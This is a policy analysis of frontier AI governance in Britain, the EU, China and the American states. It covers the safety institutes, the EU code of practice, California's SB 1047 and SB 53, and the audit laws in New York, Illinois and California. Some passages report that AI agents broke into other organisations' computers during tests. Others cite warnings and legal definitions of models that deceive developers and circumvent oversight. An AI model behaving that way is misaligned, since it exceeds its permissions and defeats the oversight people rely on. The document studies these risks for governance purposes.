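| EU | Campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament | The Parliament, and later the Commission's AI Office | Legal duties for developers, and a code on how to meet them | Safety duties for all but the most powerful general-purpose models |
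| China | University scientists and a former vice-minister | Unclear | An association that deals with foreign institutes | A duty to test models for catastrophic risks |

### Britain's institute

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left existing regulators to police how AI was used. It called specific rules for large general-purpose models premature and described existential risks only as "high impact, low probability".

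Over the next three months ministers heard from people who thought this was far too relaxed. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, and in April he warned in the *Financial Times* of a race towards "God-like AI". In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and discussed the risk of human extinction. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of GovAI, the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

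Think tanks added their own proposals in June. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would research and test advanced AI and might one day guide a regulator. The Adam Smith Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, also published a paper on superintelligence that year, so interest in the subject wasn't confined to one party or to effective altruists.

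A House of Lords committee had already suggested an AI summit in 2018, to be held in London by the end of 2019, but the committee wanted it to cover the ethical use of AI and thought many fears about the technology were out of touch with reality. Five years later the company heads proposed much the same event for a different purpose. This fits John Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which solutions exist before the problems they are attached to.

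Sunak announced the summit in June. His government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce, modelled on the one that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, but the new taskforce was first meant to give the country its own AI capabilities. Sunak put Hogarth in charge and shifted its focus to safety. Hogarth recruited Yoshua Bengio as an adviser and David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, as a researcher. His outside partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, told an effective altruism conference that people who cared about AI safety should look for government jobs or secondments, because most people in policy did not know the arguments. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, arranged to spend a day a week at the technology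 department before the summit.

The phrase "frontier AI" may have reached officials partly through the centre. According to its internal update for August 2023, the centre had presented *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Whittlestone had co-written, at 10 Downing Street to an audience that included the prime minister's AI advisers and two senior officials from the technology department. Officials may still have taken the phrase from the companies, but they knew the paper before September, when Hogarth's unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

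Some researchers objected to the recruits' outlook and connections. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called the focus on existential risk a dangerous distraction from the harm AI was already doing. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, opposed secondments from groups like his own, arguing that people with deep connections to the AI companies could not be trusted to regulate them objectively. Whittlestone answered that she also worried about company influence, and that more independent experts would reduce it. Kemp's colleague Haydn Belfield said the groups had petitioned governments for years. He doubted that they had become any more persuasive and instead thought "the world's gotten worse."

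Belfield's explanation fits the dates. The white paper took months to prepare and appeared just as the public was discovering ChatGPT, and the government changed course within a few months. ChatGPT and the companies' warnings probably prompted Sunak to act in 2023. The experts had more influence on what he did, because they had a design for a testing body and could supply people to run it.

Delegates met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some Conservatives had wanted to exclude China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would be worth far less. China attended and joined 27 other countries and the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, and America announced its own at the same time. The British institute, since renamed the AI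 Security Institute, receives about eight times as much money as its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Jack Clark of Anthropic said he would once have expected such a body to go badly wrong, and was surprised that it worked as fast as a start-up. Companies let it test their models voluntarily. Sunak said in October 2023 that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. His government therefore adopted the laboratory that experts had proposed and left out the licences and legal standards that *Frontier AI Regulation* had discussed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks stating which risks they would find unacceptable and how they would avoid them.

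### The missing British law

Labour had criticised Sunak for stopping there. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man", and the party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the July 2024 election, Kyle became technology secretary. He soon urged "humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the British state, and said ministers should use the same statecraft with them as with foreign governments.

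The planned bill was narrow, affecting only a handful of developers, and would have required companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing. In 2025 ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investors, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Kyle instead promised a "comprehensive" law that would also deal with copyright. This law would have to settle a dispute between the AI and creative industries, as Elton John, Paul McCartney and other artists were already fighting the government over whether companies could train models on their work without permission. In spring 2026 there was still no bill and no consultation, as Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained.

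Ritchie and colleagues made a detailed case for the original promise in July 2025. They proposed a regulator that would cover only the most advanced developers. Its rules could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or to any model within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. The second threshold would rise as the technology advanced. Companies would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give regulators and customers relevant information. They could choose how to meet these duties. The institute would advise the regulator but remain separate from it, because companies might share less information with a body that could punish them.

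Ritchie and colleagues also respond to people who would regulate only the uses of AI, pointing out that governments regulate both the makers and the users of medicines and aircraft. They argue that sensible rules for a few developers need not slow growth much, because most of the economic gain will come from using AI. The size of the British market is harder for them to address. A company that disliked a British rule could stop selling there, whereas few companies would give up the EU market. They therefore recommend duties close to those of the EU and to what companies promised in Seoul.

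Copying the EU's rules would remove most of a company's reason to leave Britain, but also much of the benefit of a separate law, because the company would already be complying with the same rules in the EU. Britain would mainly gain a legal right to examine models. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside America with access to almost every frontier model from the main Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. That access depends on voluntary agreements and on Washington. The Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States, though the institute had resumed its tests by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In July, after American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models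 for a time, researchers warned MPs in a briefing that such access could disappear, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A British law could only require a company to have a model tested before selling it in Britain, and could not overrule an American export ban.

By autumn 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend a cyber security bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, including those where people lost control of a system. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank on AI and data, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan gave regulators no new powers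 and placed no obligations on developers. Any duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as hospitals and power companies.

Ministers also refused to back a ban on superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)) and more than 70 MPs and peers supported (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They turned down a legal "kill switch" for emergencies as well, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal power to examine models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous system.

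On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a tipping point. He relied on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by the institute's directors, Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain, and that no reliable evidence showed today's safety methods would work on much more capable systems.

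Burnham answered with a new cabinet committee and a plan for an international "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also lists the cyber security bill and £500 million for testing and cyber defence. It asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help, but it does not propose a law on frontier developers.

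Fear of losing American investment and goodwill is the best-supported explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers also disagreed about how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Carol Weiss's theory fits the British case better than Haas's. Outside experts changed how three prime ministers from two parties talked about AI, and one of the experts' own institutions now briefs the prime minister on losing control of it, but none of this has yet produced a binding duty on developers.

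### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 classed systems by their use, so the developer of a program that ranked job applicants would have strict duties, while the developer of a model with no fixed purpose would have almost none. In its response to the Commission's consultation that summer, the Future of Life Institute asked legislators to close this gap. National governments began discussing general-purpose systems that autumn, a year before ChatGPT's release, and agreed in December 2022 that some duties should apply to such systems.

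Groups that disagreed about which dangers mattered most supported the change. The Future of Life Institute worried about catastrophe, while the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, cared more about discrimination and the power of large companies. In April 2023 AI Now published a statement in which more than 50 signatories argued that developers should not be able to use a standard legal disclaimer to pass their responsibilities to customers. *Time* magazine found that OpenAI had lobbied in the other direction, telling European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself.

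The European Parliament went furthest with its text of June 2023, which would have made every developer of a "foundation model", a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, identify and reduce foreseeable risks before putting it on the market. Attention then moved to a smaller group of very large models. In September The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI in Brussels, proposed tiers of duties, with heavier duties for more capable models. Negotiators were discussing a similar scheme in October. The timing doesn't show whether the negotiators borrowed the idea, since officials were working on the same problem.

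In November France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for the models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, while the law regulated how the models were used. Two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had argued for a similar approach because they feared that duties on models would handicap European developers trying to catch up with American ones. Mistral also had a well-placed adviser and shareholder in Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. Academics and campaign groups replied with open letters, and the Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the models out of the law.

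The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks to consider. Biden's order, issued five weeks earlier, had also covered the risk of uncontrollable AI.

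The Parliament gave up the safety duties it had wanted for all foundation models. France, Germany and Italy failed to prevent binding rules, but part of their idea survived, because developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU was already writing an AI law when ChatGPT arrived, so campaigners there only needed to widen it, while campaigners in Britain had to persuade a government to start one. Timing seems to explain the different outcomes better than any difference in the advice.

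### The drafting of the code

The Act left much of the detail to the code. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office opened the drafting to almost 1,000 participants and appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and one of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British technology department in 2023. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford University, chaired the group on how companies manage risk internally. The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts and finished the code in July 2025.

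Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. The companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could submit written comments or post and vote on questions in an online tool. The Act gives some basis for this difference, because it lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up codes, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". Developers also know how their models work and would have to follow the code. But a chair who spends an afternoon with a company's engineers will understand that company's objections better than those of a charity that gets two minutes in a plenary session.

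The third draft made this complaint more serious by moving risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to a list that companies could choose whether to assess. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that narrowing a law in this way was undemocratic. In the final version, developers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, but have more discretion in doing so.

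Companies had reason to want a short list. Several of the chairs were known for their work on catastrophic risk and may have preferred the same list for their own reasons, so the text alone can't show whose view prevailed. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

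Under the Act, the EU also has a permanent panel of independent experts who can formally alert the Commission if they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission then decides what to do. British experts outside the institute have no similar role, and the institute's directors can write to the prime minister but cannot start a legal process.

### China's association

China's best-known advisers on AI safety work inside institutions that the state funds or supervises. The Carnegie study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how a few of them brought about the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is based on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

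The central figures in China have ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also took a leading part. Xue had chaired the committee that produced official ethical norms in 2021, which said that AI must always remain under human control. But the government's binding rules in those years dealt mostly with content it considered politically harmful.

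In 2023 several Chinese scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and a Chinese delegation attended the Bletchley summit. Once Britain and America had founded AI safety institutes, a Chinese counterpart became an obvious request. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and several Chinese speakers responded warmly. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety. It did not specify which dangers the system should address, and an official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations.

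Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, but the government avoided choosing between them. The association that appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Fu wrote that it had "government support", but no department has publicly claimed it. Singer and colleagues could find no evidence that it had its own staff or budget as of June 2025, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

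Chinese advisers can speak openly about extinction. Yao told a large official conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", less than a month after President Xi Jinping had praised his scientific work in a public letter. Others who have spoken up include the heads of state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, according to logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

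Chinese advisers have much less room to oppose government policy. University presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities follow national goals. Nobody in China can campaign publicly against the leadership's AI plans the way ControlAI campaigns in London. Advisers therefore present safety as a help to development. The association's name puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. When Fu introduced it to foreign readers, she also defended freely published models, in which Chinese companies are strong, against Bengio's warnings. She may hold this view sincerely, but foreign readers can't easily tell, because an adviser who wanted China to slow down would have good reasons not to say so.

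Singer and colleagues call the association a significant victory for these advisers and think it may be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring and emergency response. But the leaders had their own reasons to want an association, since it let China take part in meetings of foreign institutes without placing any duty on Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had described the leaders as acutely worried about falling further behind America. So far, the evidence of influence within China consists mostly of official statements.

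Voluntary promises show the same limits. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the ministry guides. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing when companies renewed these commitments under the association's name in July 2025, and that no Chinese signatory of the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Chinese laboratories do test for some catastrophic risks, such as whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals. Contact with foreign experts gave China a body that resembles theirs, so Haas's theory explains the shape of China's institutions better than it explains what that body does.

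### Advice to many governments at once

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give all these governments the same account of the evidence. The countries at Bletchley agreed to commission it, and Britain provided the secretariat and asked Bengio to lead the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers decided what went in. Zeng sat on the panel, other Chinese scientists served as senior advisers, and the writers included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing.

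The founding statement at Bletchley said that the report would summarise existing research and would not recommend policies. Governments that disagree about regulation can all nominate experts to such a project because it will not judge their laws. Without having to agree on recommendations, the experts can also record where they disagree. On loss of control, the 2025 edition said that experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause it but differed greatly on how likely it was within the next several years, so a minister could cite the passage to justify either passing a law or waiting.

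Because the report makes no recommendations for governments to accept or reject, its influence is hard to trace. Researchers have used it more visibly than ministers have. In their case for a British regulator, Ritchie and colleagues cite it when arguing that the most extreme risks involve systems acting on their own. The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research that scientists from several countries agreed on in 2025, explicitly builds on it. The experts whom California's governor asked for advice on frontier AI also cited it, a few months before the state passed its own law.

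## How were the American state laws on frontier AI designed?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the binding American rules come from three states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted its law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws draw heavily on a California bill that failed in 2024.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power.

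SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same compute threshold as in Biden's executive order. The bill would have regulated how developers behaved, whereas the order had asked them for information. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to protect its model from theft before training began and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, using standards from a new state board. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat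 offence. For the cheapest model covered, that came to about $10 million and $30 million.

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill. Supporters argued that the largest companies had already publicly promised to test for such dangers, so the law would mostly make them keep that promise. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that developers would stop publishing the models that universities depend on. Wiener had already limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, and he answered OpenAI that Congress had done nothing. In August he accepted several changes that Anthropic wanted, and both houses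 passed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI's abilities were heading, though he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

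Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models, so that was probably not his main objection. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut their models down, and its penalties are much smaller. The lighter burden on developers explains his change of mind better than the reasons he gave in 2024.

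### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models. One was Li, who had opposed the bill and whose start-up, World Labs, had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz. The others were Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice. The group endorsed several ideas held by supporters of SB 1047, who had had reason to expect a report hostile to regulation.

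The group reviewed existing research and the history of other industries. It published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The group took no position on any particular bill. The first two names on the report are Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie, who also co-wrote the study of China's AI safety association.

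Much of the report's argument rests on a comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do. The report therefore recommends that governments ensure this knowledge reaches officials and outside experts, and it says much less about which models a company should be free to release.

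The report also warns that people could lose control of AI, because sufficiently capable systems may deceive people to reach their objectives, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms". This could happen while a company is still using a model internally, so Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argued that rules that apply only from release would come too late.

### What SB 53 took from the report

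Wiener had started 2025 with a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the report came out, he added duties on developers. The Assembly committee compared many of the recommendations with the bill's clauses. *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, CSET's database of AI laws, has the text that Newsom signed.

| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 says | Result |
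|---|---|---|
| Judge AI by the risk it adds to what search engines and other tools already allow | Leaves out harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form | Taken up |
| Make developers disclose risks and how they reduce them | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Taken up, with no minimum standard of safety |
| Oversee models that companies use internally | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of these risks, normally every three months | Taken up, but the public cannot see them |
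| Require developers to report serious incidents and let users report them too | Developers report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; anyone else may report | Taken up, though several kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | Partly taken up; contractors have no protection |
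| Avoid relying on a single threshold, and be able to change the measure as well as the number | Uses 10^26 operations; a state department recommends changes each year from 2027, but only legislators can make them | Weakened |
| Avoid thresholds based on the size of the company | Reserves the main duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Rejected |
| Have outsiders evaluate safety | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Mostly left out |

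The most important requirement is the safety framework, in which a company explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights. The Act lets the company set these policies itself but requires it to follow them. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its own framework, publishes a false statement or fails to report an incident. A strict promise therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

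The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Act also requires the framework to deal with models that circumvent oversight inside the company, and its wording here is nearly the same as the report's.

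The reporting duty is narrower. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident might therefore go unreported, even though officials need this kind of early warning.

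SB 53 improves on earlier thresholds by counting the computation in every stage of training, including the later stages that Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to ignore. But it doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions, so Toby Ord's objection still applies.

Opponents of the bill won most of these changes in its last weeks. On 5 September Wiener cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and deleted a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted more changes. They called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could sue. They also argued against the bill by quoting the working group's warning that a small company, such as DeepSeek,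 could build a risky model. This was a reasonable objection, and in the Act's findings the legislators accepted that smaller developers may become dangerous and that further laws may then be needed.

Anthropic quoted the same report in favour of the bill, writing that SB 53 put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. But the audits had been removed, so little verification was left. Anthropic argued more convincingly that, although it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published much of this information, a legal duty would keep them from publishing less under competitive pressure.

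The report probably shaped the bill, given the dates and the Act's praise for the working group's "sound principles". But most of the ideas were already in circulation. The companies had been writing safety frameworks since before the Seoul summit, and two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The working group's main contribution was probably political, because it was hard for Newsom to dismiss advice he had requested. He called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

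### New York's late changes

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Their version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. It also allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in their next session, and so can negotiate after the final vote. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way in December. The amended Act follows California's SB 53 closely, omits the ban on release, and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

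Governors in both states rejected rules about what companies may release, then accepted rules about disclosure. This matches Haas's expectation that expert advice has less influence as political conflict grows.

### The case for outside verification

A state that relies on disclosure needs to know whether the disclosures are true. Under SB 53, the attorney general can punish a false report but may never learn that it was false unless a whistleblower comes forward. Researchers had been working on this problem for years, and their proposals differ on what outside reviewers should check.

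In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework. GovAI developed methods for such reviews in 2025. Assessing adequacy also involves judging whether the framework is good enough, which is harder because experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper in GovAI's list of publications, uses "auditing" more broadly, to include rigorous verification of developers' claims about safety and security.

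In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would license private bodies to regulate AI developers. The government would decide what results it wanted, and each developer would have to hire one of these bodies to achieve them. The bodies would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would monitor them and withdraw the licences of bad ones. Clark and Hadfield thought this would suit a field where methods change quickly and governments struggle to hire experts.

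In the bills that followed, such a body is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The danger is that developers will choose whichever IVO is easiest to satisfy. Economists led by Esther Duflo studied the same problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For another group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch.

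### Illinois requires an audit

California had deleted its audit clause, but Illinois legislators passed a very similar one less than nine months later. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the rest of the law follows California's SB 53, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York.

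The Illinois Act requires each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company whose revenue passes $500 million after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

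The auditor must have suitable experience, stay independent of the developer and get access to all the materials it needs, according to DLA Piper (2026). Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any serious departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. State officials can see the report, and the developer publishes a redacted version. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

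The audit is mainly a compliance review. The Act requires a company to have a framework for catastrophic risks but lets the company decide how much risk to accept. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company runs all the tests it promised, even if the tests are too easy. Still, the audit would expose a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it. Under SB 53 alone, people outside the company might not find out.

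The Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Unlike financial auditing, AI auditing has almost no such standards. When the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed an earlier auditing bill, they called the supply of AI auditors and standards "virtually non-existent". But few people will train as AI auditors before a law creates work for them, and the Illinois Act gives them until 2028 to prepare.

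OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. In 2024 Anthropic had argued that outside testing would probably become compulsory, but that nobody yet knew how to design it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, calling for compulsory outside testing and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. This would restore something like SB 1047's ban on risky releases, which no state has adopted.

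### California regulates the auditors

California legislators began with rules for AI auditors. They passed two bills, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 came from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, and later changed a great deal. In the early version described in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and developers of certified systems would have had some protection from lawsuits. That protection gave companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but it also meant that a certificate from a body the developer had paid could make it harder for an injured person to win in court.

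By January 2026 McNerney had added to the plan a seven-member state commission that would set standards for AI systems (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI, such as medicine, finance and transport. McNerney eventually dropped the commission and gave the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

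The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency considers whether they have the expertise and independence to assess an AI system's risks. The Act sets no deadline for approving the first IVO, and nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the agency's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Removing the legal protection addressed the fear that companies would buy certificates, but it also gave them less reason to volunteer for audits.

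AB 1405 applies more widely, to everyone who sells audits that check whether AI systems have the controls state law requires. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out such audits. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
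|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | An independent auditor hired by the developer | An IVO approved by the state | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who is checked | Large frontier developers | Any AI company that asks | AI auditors |
| Against what standard | The Act, including the developer's own framework | The IVO's methods, under state criteria | Rules on independence, honesty and reporting |
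| From when | 1 January 2028 | After the state publishes criteria, due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| What remains voluntary | Going beyond the Act's requirements | Hiring an IVO at all | Buying an audit, unless another law requires it |

### Who pays the auditor?

All three laws let a company choose its own auditor. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out an open bribe, but the auditor still hopes a satisfied client will hire it again next year, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

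AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on work where a financial or personal connection could reasonably affect their judgement, and from seeking a job with a client during an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client, and kept them from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. Auditors can now apply for a job with a client as soon as the audit ends.

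The policy framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay proposed paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund. This would be closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, but neither state adopted the proposal.

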